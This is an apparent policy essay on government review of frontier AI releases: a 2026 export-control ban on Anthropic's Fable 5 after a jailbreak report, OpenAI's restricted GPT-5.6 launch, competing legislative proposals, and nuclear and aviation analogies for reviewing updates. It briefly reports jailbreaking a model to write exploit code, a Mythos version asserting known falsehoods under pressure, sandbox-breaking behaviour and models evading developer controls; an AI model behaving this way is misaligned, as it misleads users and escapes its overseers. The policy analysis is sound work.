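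The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control semiconductor sales to China. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls export controls on AI models and on access to them unprecedented.

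In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the directive by writing that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic understood the real trigger to be a *jailbreak*, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Both explanations could be true, since a foreign intelligence service could use a jailbreak, but the letter gave Anthropic no specifics.

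Anthropic later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic was testing its own product, but other researchers could repeat the tests because the comparison models are widely available.

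### How the ban ended

The department lifted the ban in two stages. A letter of 26 June let Anthropic supply Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a list of approved organisations. Lutnick had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for these models. On 30 June the department dropped the licence requirement for both models (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026) in Fortune.

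In between, Anthropic changed the safeguards by training a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests during routine programming. Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, tried the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that the researchers considered both extraordinarily strong.

So the government in effect reviewed a change to a model's safeguards before letting the product back on the market. None of the state laws would clearly have required Anthropic even to report that change.

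Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with those models' safeguards. It promised to share new safeguards built in response to serious jailbreaks as well. These promises are broader than the executive order, which concerns only cyber capabilities and refers to models but not the filters around them.

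### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices cited security concerns and asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. According to The Information, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that agreeing was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible.

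On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved their participation. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, which does not show whether officials could have rejected any of them. OpenAI also said it did not want this arrangement to become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was working with the administration on a "repeatable process" for later models.

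CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. By 8 July the administration had lifted the restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

### Emergency action or approval without a process?

One can read the Fable 5 directive as a necessary emergency measure. On 12 June, officials had a report that someone had bypassed the safeguards of a model that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. They could not immediately know what else the method would unlock. If it had unlocked the model's full cyber capabilities, attackers could have done serious damage during a month of careful review. No AI law gave any American official the power to suspend the model. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that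 the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model and that no interagency review was required (S&P Global, 2026). The ban was temporary and ended with a stronger filter in place.

Safety regulators commonly have emergency powers of this sort. Britain's COMAH authority, for example, can shut down an installation with seriously deficient precautions without first finishing a full assessment.

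The legal basis for the Fable 5 directive was much weaker, however. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a rule on military intelligence users from particular countries, yet the directive applied to all foreign nationals, including those from allied countries. It is also unclear whether a customer who sends a question to a model and reads the answer has received an export. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. An employee who handles the model's weights probably does receive the technology, but a customer never sees the weights.

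The department could reply that access to a model gives away some of its technology, because foreign companies can train their own models on large numbers of its answers. According to the essay, this reply is unconvincing because the same rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program as an export, even though a skilled engineer could reconstruct the original code from it. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June.

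Critics in Congress were more concerned about the lack of any process. Two Democrats and two Republicans wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether the department had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what would have to happen for it to lift the ban (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). An offshore operator can find most of the equivalent information in published documents before it submits anything, including the principles assessors apply and the day each stage should end.

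Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute and based on technical facts. It warned that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, almost no company could release a new one, because every safeguard in the industry has weaknesses of this kind.

Later tests cannot show whether the directive was reasonable when it was issued, because an emergency decision can be right on the evidence available and still turn out to have been unnecessary. But the government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so it could have asked its own testers how serious the report was. The department has not published its evaluation, so the public largely has to trust its judgment that there was an emergency.

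The emergency argument hardly applies to GPT-5.6. OpenAI had not released the model, so there was nothing to recall, and neither OpenAI nor the administration publicly identified a specific failure in its safeguards. OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's main product off the market. Kessler later made the connection explicit when a congressman asked how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily. S&P Global quotes him as saying that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the order's pathway.

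A voluntary procedure backed by that threat works much like prior acceptance, whatever the White House calls it. It was quick in this case, with GPT-5.6 spending less than two weeks in restricted release, compared with 90 days for a change to an offshore platform. But OpenAI had no published standard to meet, and the government had no deadline for deciding, so the next developer cannot tell from this case how long its review will take or what might cause it to fail.

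### The framework nobody outside has seen

The executive order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework. The government has not published it, so the public knows little beyond the order's outline. Whether a model is covered depends on a classified test, whose results the agencies share with developers "as appropriate". The order also does not specify what happens if the government's testers find something alarming on day 29.

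The order's biggest gap in regulating changes is that it does not mention updates, only models "under development" and their release. A developer that retrains a covered model, or relaxes its filters six weeks after launch, cannot tell from the order whether it should offer the government another 30 days. At the July hearing, Kessler said he expected the government to develop more rules on frontier releases, but when a Republican member asked about the bureau's policies, he replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

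The table shows what triggers each rule, when the developer must comply, who receives the information and whether anyone can stop a release.

| Rule and starting date | Trigger | Timing | Recipient | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, January 2026 | New or substantially modified frontier model | Before or at release | The public | None in the act |
| New York RAISE Act, January 2027 | As in California | Before or at release | The public | Only for failure to file a disclosure statement, with a fine of $1,000 a day |
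| Illinois SB 315, January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | As in California, plus a yearly audit | Before or at release; audit report within 30 days of receipt | The public; the state also receives the audit report | As in New York |
| EU code of practice, July 2025, for companies that sign | New general-purpose model with serious risks, or a change that undermines the case for accepting them | Report by release; updates within five business days of completion | AI Office | The Commission can require restriction, withdrawal or recall, under the AI Act |
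| EU rules for high-risk systems, December 2027 or August 2028 | Substantial modification not planned in the first assessment | New assessment before the changed system goes on sale | Usually the provider's own files | National authorities can order withdrawal |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Model that passes a classified cyber threshold | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners, if the developer agrees | Federal agencies | None in the order |
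| "Is informed" letter, as used in June 2026 | The Commerce Department's own decision | At once, before or after release | The company, which receives the letter | Licence needed before any foreign national has access |

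## Proposals for government review before AI models are released

American officials used export controls to take Fable 5 offline because no AI law let them suspend a model. According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Congress was considering many AI measures by August 2026, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for a federal law.

The main proposals would have someone outside the company test the most capable models. They differ on what triggers a test, whether a modified version needs another one, who does the testing, whether anyone can stop a release, and what happens if the testers are late.

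### OpenAI: a test without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint from 2 June 2026, would make CAISI a permanent institution. Once CAISI had the expertise and capacity, developers of the most capable models would have to let it evaluate those models before public release. It would assess what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains in the system customers would use. CAISI could recommend precautions, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain its response to them.

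The blueprint calls for "clear thresholds" for re-evaluating later versions of a model but does not propose any. CAISI would test the safeguards together with the model, so a developer that loosened a filter would be changing something CAISI had tested. But if the thresholds measured only extra training, that change would not trigger a new evaluation.

The requirement applies before public release, so a company could use a new model internally for months beforehand. OpenAI proposes covering internal use separately, through periodic assessments by private organisations that CAISI certifies.

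The blueprint would give CAISI a statutory deadline. If CAISI missed it for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. FDA's 30-day wait for moderate drug changes is similar, but FDA can use the 30 days to reply that a change needs full approval. CAISI could not delay or block a release even if it finished on time and found something alarming, so a missed deadline would deprive the public only of a published warning.

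### What if the testers are overloaded?

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology named after the blueprint, Khan (2026) objects that the requirement "binds least when capacity is thinnest". Suppose the deadline is 30 days and CAISI has enough staff to evaluate two models in that time. If four arrive in the same week, two can go on sale untested, and those might be the two most dangerous. A developer that expected bad results could choose a busy week to submit.

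Khan suggests either funding CAISI well enough to keep up or changing what happens when it misses a deadline, for example by allowing a time-limited extension. With another 30 days, CAISI could evaluate the other two models. An extension would clear a temporary backlog but would not help much with a permanent shortage of capacity, because it also runs out, and the law would then need another rule for what happens if CAISI has not responded.

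Khan gives part of the reasonable case for OpenAI's design. The design avoids putting "a single government censor" between a company and its customers. A company that ignored a published warning from CAISI would have to explain itself to those customers, and perhaps later to a court, because OpenAI's proposal would preserve liability for severe harms. Khan considers this combination workable for most of the framework.

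The state of the science also supports OpenAI's position. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. A veto based on unreliable tests would block some safe models and let some dangerous ones through. If CAISI published an unreliable result, outside experts could at least dispute it while the model remained available.

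Khan replies that neither a published warning nor a lawsuit will undo a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped someone release. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that CAISI's testing would shift safety "toward preventing harm before it occurs", but under the blueprint the testing could prevent harm only if the developer acted on the results.

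### Anthropic's June framework

Anthropic published its framework eight days after OpenAI's and two days before the Commerce Department suspended Fable 5. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarises the framework, proposes giving the government legal authority to "block or deter" a deployment when the risk of a catastrophe is significant. It proposes that this authority go further than current law or any of the proposals then before Congress. Companies that broke the rules would pay penalties tied to their worldwide revenue, and the penalties would rise with repeated violations.

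The rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold as in the EU, but only if the developer earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. Each developer would test its own models and regularly engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports.

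Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared government review of AI models to the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) regulation of aircraft. Models would go through testing and auditing, and the government would block or reverse the release of any that did not meet high safety standards. The FAA approves an aircraft's design before airlines can fly it, so the comparison suggests prior acceptance. But the proposal's phrase "block or deter" could also cover something much weaker, since a large fine after release might deter a company without anyone reviewing the model first. Anthropic accepts in its summary that policymakers could begin with a lighter approach. The summary gives no deadline for the evaluators and no test for when an update needs a new evaluation.

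### The October draft

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

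The word "imminent" could exclude many risks. For example, an evaluator might find that a new model can guide a beginner through most of the steps of making a dangerous virus. A judge could well decide that this risk was foreseeable but not imminent, because somebody would still have to decide to make the virus, and the work might take months.

Private evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess each company and its models periodically. The companies could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the results. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), an evaluator that found a listed type of imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

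The department could not then block the model on its own authority. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that it would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public.

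Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The wording does favour the developer, though the objection is a little overstated. The department would already have had to show a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, and a judge would be unlikely to ignore that.

### Is the draft consistent with the framework?

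An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in" the June framework. The bill does match the framework in outline, since both rely on outside evaluators and give the government some way to block a dangerous model. The court's role in the bill also fits with the safeguards against government overreach promised in the framework.

In June, Anthropic wanted "qualified" evaluators, with governments and industry setting standards for them. The October draft is hard to reconcile with that, because it lets evaluators certify themselves and does not allow the Commerce Department to set standards for them or to define a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects self-certified evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

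The two documents also differ on *preemption*, the power of a federal law to override state laws. The full framework from Anthropic (2026) would keep preemption narrow, with any ambiguity "resolved in favor of preserving state authority", and would not affect claims under state common law. The draft would override state frontier AI laws such as SB 53 and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks the draft would probably make a court order against a dangerous model harder to get than under existing law. If so, it would do the opposite of what Anthropic asked for in June, which was more authority than current law provides.

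Hashim attributes the difference to the government's treatment of Anthropic and thinks the company wrote the draft to protect itself. That seems likely, since Commerce had shut down Anthropic's newest models in an evening. But a safeguard written with one hostile administration in mind would also restrain a competent regulator with good evidence.

Hashim does say that the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research are better than those of its main rival in Congress. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

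Anthropic's latest position goes well beyond release decisions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the company, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier AI generally. The speed limit would apply to work inside the company, before CAISI had a product to test. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction but wanted a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China on an international slowdown.

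### The FRONTIER Act: private verifiers and emergency orders

Hashim compares Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. The bill relies on *independent verification organisations*, which are government-licensed private auditors that work for the AI companies they check.

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, describes how the bill would deal with a dangerous model. A verifier that determines a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must report it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the model, even during development. The order could therefore cover a model in internal use, which OpenAI's pre-release evaluation would not cover.

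However, Sexton notes that the bill does not require anyone to decide before a model's release whether to block it. A company could release a new model or an update without waiting for a favourable verdict, so a slow verifier would not delay the release. The bill resembles COMAH, under which British chemical plants mostly make their own changes but the authority can shut down a dangerous installation. The bill lets the government act much faster than Anthropic's draft does, because the Secretary can issue the order without first persuading a judge.

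It is not obvious that the verifiers should be private. Khan argues that licensing outside assessors makes sense when the government has too many assessments to handle, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers might be quicker to set up, and the companies would not be paying them. Khan concedes that the workload could grow as companies produce more versions and use more models internally, so a mix of government and private testers might work.

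Supporters of private verifiers hope that using them would keep politics out of the decision. The FRONTIER Act mostly loses that advantage because a member of the president's cabinet decides whether to issue the order.

### The Senate talks

Senators were discussing a broader power in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report on negotiations between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers would have a *duty of care*, meaning they would have to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when designing their products. The government could block certain models that it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would test the models, and had published no text.

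The senators were also considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The company would have to show that its precautions were adequate, as it would in a British safety case, but only when the secretary asked.

In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and other advocacy organisations went further, calling for binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. They also wanted more examination of models before companies deploy them, internally or externally. This examination would cover internal use, which a rule that applies only at release would not.

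Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

### Third Way: no release without a pass

Sexton's own proposal comes closest to prior acceptance. Before releasing a frontier model in the United States, a company would need an independent evaluation of whether the model was safe to release, and it could not release a model that failed. Either CAISI or licensed private verifiers could do the evaluation.

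The memo compares AI with cars, medicines and nuclear technology, which it describes as vetted before they reach the public. Medicines and reactors support the argument, but cars fit it less well because American carmakers certify their own new models as meeting federal safety standards.

Sexton would soften the requirement in several ways. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get a new model first. A decision to block a model would be temporary and as reversible as possible. Evaluation would continue throughout development and after release, because a judgement that a model is safe can turn out to be wrong.

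The memo does not specify how large an update must be to require a new decision, or how long the reviewer could take. Without a deadline, the company would presumably have to wait until the reviewer decided. Sexton acknowledges that the FDA can take years to act, and wants Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $15 million to at least $100 million a year.

| Proposal | What triggers review | Modified versions | Who tests | Can anyone stop a release? | If the reviewer is late |
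|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI blueprint, June 2026 | Public release of one of the most capable models | New evaluation above thresholds still to be set | CAISI | No | Company may release |
| Anthropic framework, June 2026 | Regular evaluation of large developers | No test for updates in the summary | The developer, with an independent review | Yes, the government could "block or deter" | No deadline in the summary |
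| Anthropic draft bill, October 2026 | Periodic evaluation | Covered by the periodic evaluation | Self-certified private evaluators | Yes, by court order | Release does not appear to depend on the evaluation |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Oversight by verifiers | No decision required before release | Licensed private verifiers | Yes, by emergency order | Release does not wait |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Yes, but the extent was undecided | Undecided |
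| Third Way memo, August 2026 | Launch of a new frontier model | Evaluation continues after release | CAISI or licensed private verifiers | Yes | No deadline, so the company would presumably wait |

Rules for modified versions are the least developed part of these proposals. A periodic evaluation will eventually cover an update, but possibly months after customers start using it. A review at launch will miss the update unless someone decides the new version counts as a new model. The nuclear industry needed a rewritten rule and years of guidance to define which changes need a new review, even though nuclear plants change much more slowly than AI models.

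### Does the government need a new power?

Jeffrey Kessler testified in July that the Commerce Department already had tools to limit the spread of models, which suggests that the government may not need to review them before release. The Fable 5 episode gives this view some support, since the government acted within hours and the model became available again with a stronger filter.

But the directive barred only foreign nationals. A company that could check its users' nationality might have kept serving Americans, including any who wanted to build a weapon.

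Sexton also objects that the government responded very differently to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, although the two models had similar capabilities. The department may have had a good reason for the difference, but without published criteria nobody outside it can tell.

Anthropic's *Policy* supports the state transparency laws but says transparency is not enough for the most serious risks, such as AI that helps people create biological weapons. A company can still release a dangerous model after publishing an accurate account of it.

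### Would approval protect the largest companies?

Any review takes money and time, which large companies can spare more easily than small ones. Khan compares OpenAI's audits and evaluations to a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches just as it is about to compete at the frontier. OpenAI's blueprint says a law should not lock in today's industry structure, but Khan replies that this depends on where the threshold is set and who pays, and the blueprint specifies neither.

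Anthropic's size threshold partly addresses the objection, because a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research could pay for a $10 million evaluation by increasing that budget by 1%. But the threshold would also exempt a small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model. Sexton would define frontier models by training volume and capability, and does not propose an exemption for small firms.

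Waiting may be a bigger problem than fees. An established developer can keep selling its current model while a reviewer examines the next one, but a newcomer with a single model earns nothing from it until the review ends. OpenAI's deadline would limit this disadvantage. Under Third Way's proposal, the disadvantage would depend on how quickly the reviewer worked.

Large companies could also gain by influencing the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with frontier developers on methods for measuring recursive self-improvement, and to use measurements the developers supply. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark defines what counts as dangerous. An established company might, without bad intent, favour tests that suit the way it already builds models. Khan accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise, but wants it to keep the final say, publish its methods and have outsiders validate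 them.

### Could a president misuse the power?

A government that can block a model for safety reasons could also use safety as a pretext to punish a company that had criticised it, or to favour one whose executives had supported the president. Sexton, who wants mandatory vetting, warns that the current administration or a later one could "weaponize" release authority. The temptation may be greater with AI developers than with offshore platform operators, because millions of people use AI models to find information and write about politics.

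The main reply is that the government already has the power in practice. Sexton calls a standing veto over releases "the status quo". ARI's August framework went further, stating that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A statute could at least specify the criteria and make officials give reasons. Khan adds that under American administrative law, an agency that revises binding requirements normally must invite public comment and explain each change. That would make it harder to invent a new standard for one disfavoured company.

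Courts offer further protection, but how much depends heavily on who has to sue. Under the terms Reuters reported from the Senate talks, the government would block the model and the company could then sue. The model would probably stay off the market in the meantime, so an administration could do serious damage with an order that a court later overturned. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to sue, so a dangerous model would presumably remain available while the judge considered the evidence. One compromise would let officials suspend a model for a few days and require a court's approval for anything longer.

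A new law would also have to address the government's existing powers, including export controls. If Congress set strict conditions for blocking a model but left export controls unchanged, an administration that could not meet those conditions could send another letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

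## Can the firm or the regulator tell which changes matter?

Unless a regulator reviews every change, somebody has to decide which ones need a review. The NRC leaves that decision to reactor operators, California leaves it to AI developers, and most of the proposals in Congress don't settle it. All of these arrangements depend on someone being able to recognise a dangerous change before it takes effect.

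That assumption failed at the San Onofre nuclear plant in California and during the development of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. At San Onofre, neither the company nor the regulator noticed the flaw. Boeing knew it had made a piece of software more powerful, but the officials assessing the aircraft did not fully know about the change.

### San Onofre: a flaw nobody had noticed

In a reactor like those at San Onofre, hot radioactive water flows through thousands of thin tubes inside a *steam generator* and boils the clean water around them. The steam drives the turbine. If a tube leaks, radioactive water gets into the steam.

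The plant's operator, Southern California Edison, ordered new steam generators for Units 2 and 3 from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. It evaluated the replacement under 10 CFR 50.59, which sets eight criteria for deciding whether a change needs the NRC's approval. Edison concluded that it needed licence amendments for a few related items, such as its criteria for inspecting and repairing tubes, but not for installing the generators themselves. In 2009 NRC inspectors reviewed the evaluation for Unit 2 and found no problems. Edison installed Unit 2's generators in January 2010 and Unit 3's a year later.

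On 31 January 2012, a tube in Unit 3 leaked. The estimated radiation dose to the public was 0.00005 millirem, against a yearly limit of 100. But more than 100 tubes had worn by rubbing against each other, and eight failed pressure tests, according to the NRC. Edison never restarted either reactor and announced in June 2013 that it would retire both.

According to *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*, an internal NRC review by Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015), the tubes degraded because Mitsubishi's computer models had miscalculated the flow of steam and water around them. The tubes bend into a U at the top, and the real flow made the bends vibrate in the plane of the U. Designers everywhere had guarded against sideways vibration, which is more likely, and assumed that the same supports would also prevent in-plane vibration. San Onofre was the first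 known case in which the supports failed to prevent it.

The NRC staff concluded that Edison had been right not to seek an amendment for the generators. Edison had made a minor mistake in its written evaluation when it treated a switch between two computer programs as an adjustment to one method rather than the adoption of another. More seriously, it had violated a separate rule that requires operators to verify their designs. As Dapas and colleagues put it, 50.59 "is not a process for verifying design adequacy". An operator applies the eight criteria after its engineers have determined that the change is safe. If the engineers are wrong, the operator can apply all eight in good faith and still install a faulty generator.

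The NRC's inspector general was less satisfied. The office's report, *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), covers whether Edison needed an amendment and whether the NRC could have found the problem by reviewing one. The inspector general reported that Edison had changed at least 14 calculation methods listed in its safety report without mentioning them in its screening. According to The Hill's *Nuke regulator faulted for California plant oversight*, the inspector general saw "no assurance" that the inspectors had reached the right conclusion in 2009. Even with the evidence available, two parts of the same agency disagreed on whether the company had sorted the change correctly.

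### Would a licence review have found it?

According to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*, a former deputy administrator of the NRC's regional office told the inspector general that Edison should have applied for an amendment and that the NRC would not have approved the design. Utility Dive reported, more cautiously, that a review might have revealed the flaw.

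The NRC's guidance for its reviewers was vague about vibration in steam generator tubes, and three years after the leak the available design tools still did not fully account for the kind that caused it. A reviewer who shared the industry's assumption would probably have checked only for sideways vibration and found the supports adequate.

But a reviewer who didn't understand the vibration might still have asked why the design seemed so far outside past experience. When NRC staff later compared San Onofre's generators with those at other plants, the limited data suggested that the flow conditions went beyond any the industry had run successfully. The staff therefore proposed new guidance, under which reviewers would first check whether a generator closely resembled a proven design and would examine its calculations in detail only if it did not.

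In effect, this sorts changes by how unfamiliar they are as well as by how much harm the company expects, so it still works when the company has estimated the harm wrongly.

After the leak, some members of the public also suspected that Edison had designed the generators to avoid a licence review. The NRC staff decided that a company may do this, because a change that meets none of the criteria leaves the public adequately protected. This is reasonable if the company's calculations are right, but at San Onofre they were wrong.

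### The 737 MAX: an assessment of the earlier software

The FAA has to certify a new airliner before airlines can fly it. In June 2012, Boeing applied to have the 737 MAX certified as a modified version of the 737, which was first certified in 1967. Under the FAA's rule for changed products, Boeing had to show that the changed parts of the aircraft, and any parts those changes affected, met the applicable standards, but it did not have to reassess the rest.

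One of the new parts was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. Boeing designed it for tight turns at high speed, then modified it during development to work at low speed as well, where the nose tended to pitch up. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), this change turned a "relatively benign system" into a "much more aggressive" one. The review panel came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

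At that point, several groups should have looked at MCAS again. The panel found that Boeing had not updated some of its certification documents to reflect the change, and had not consistently updated its safety assessment. Nobody had identified the extra work the stronger system might create for pilots. The FAA had delegated a large share of the approvals to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf, and FAA staff knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's proposals independently.

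The FAA board that evaluates pilot training was also not fully aware of MCAS, because the description of the system was removed from the draft flight crew manual during certification. The board therefore could not properly judge what pilots needed to learn about it.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. According to the German broadcaster DW, investigators suspected that the flight-control software MCAS had pushed the planes' noses down because a single faulty sensor wrongly indicated a stall.

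Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) summarised the panel's finding as a failure by Boeing to brief regulators adequately. The panel itself spread responsibility more widely, concluding that the FAA may have had too few specialists on the project and that some of its engineers had little experience of key technical features. It also recommended investigating whether the delegation system had become so bureaucratic that it discouraged communication. Boeing employees who acted for the FAA reportedly faced undue pressure.

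Prior acceptance was already in force here, but the FAA did not review the stronger version of MCAS. If it had, it would have had a better chance of catching the fault than the NRC did at San Onofre, because finding the problem required no new science. Boeing's analysis assumed that pilots would act immediately to relieve heavy forces on the controls, but the crews in the two accidents did not respond that way. The FAA could have tested the assumption by watching how ordinary airline pilots responded to a failed sensor in a simulator. It is less certain that the FAA would have thought of this test, because it had very few experts in how people interact with machines on its certification staff.

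An AI developer could easily repeat this failure by giving outside evaluators an early version of a model, training it further while they work, and releasing a version that nobody outside the company has tested. A rule on updates therefore has to cover changes made during a review as well as after it.

The panel also found that the FAA's rule worked for individual changes but not for their cumulative effects.

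### Five possible triggers for reviewing an AI update

An AI law could use several kinds of evidence to decide which updates need a review. Each would miss some dangerous updates and flag some harmless ones.

| Trigger | A dangerous change it would miss | A harmless change it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of extra training | A short training run that makes the model much better at hacking | A long run that teaches the model several new languages |
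| New version name | A weaker filter on a model that keeps its old name | A faster version of the same model, sold under a new number |
| Large benchmark gain | A version with the same scores that more often exceeds its permissions | A repair to a filter that had been blocking harmless test questions |
| New dangerous capability | A looser filter on a capability the model already had | An ability to find software flaws that older public models can also find |
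| Weakened safeguards | A more capable model behind the same filter | Removal of a filter rule that blocked only harmless requests |

Training compute is the easiest of these to measure, and several laws already use it to decide which models they cover. But some important changes need no training. Anthropic says that when it found weaknesses in how Mythos 5 handled some child safety topics, it dealt with them largely by editing the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. That change made the product safer, but a developer could delete such instructions just as quickly.

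Companies choose the version names of their models. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a safety report, *System Card* (2026), and revised the report two days later. By then Anthropic had replaced its original safeguard against using the model to develop other frontier models, but it kept the name Fable 5. The same model can also have different names, as with Fable and Mythos.

Benchmarks have the opposite problem, because a score can change sharply when the model has not. When Fable 5 came back online in July, its score on one set of debugging tasks fell from 86.2 to 25.9. *Judge the whole stack, not the model card* (Saxton, 2026) explains that only three of the run's twelve tasks reached Fable 5. A new filter sent the other nine to a different model, and the benchmark counted each of those as a zero. If Anthropic had then made the filter more precise, the score might have risen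 by 60 points without any change to the model.

A coding benchmark would also not measure honesty. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. A developer could release a version with that fault and a better coding score, and accurately describe it as an improvement on the benchmark.

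A new dangerous capability is much closer to what a regulator cares about, but somebody has to think to test for it. Mitsubishi's engineers did test their design for the kind of vibration they expected.

Safeguards are also worth watching, but the number of requests they block is a misleading measure. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with falls of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which could well be true, since the earlier filters stopped a lot of harmless work. But a filter that lets attackers through will also block fewer requests. Telling the two cases apart requires measuring the share of dangerous requests that the filter still stops.

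### Two versions of Mythos

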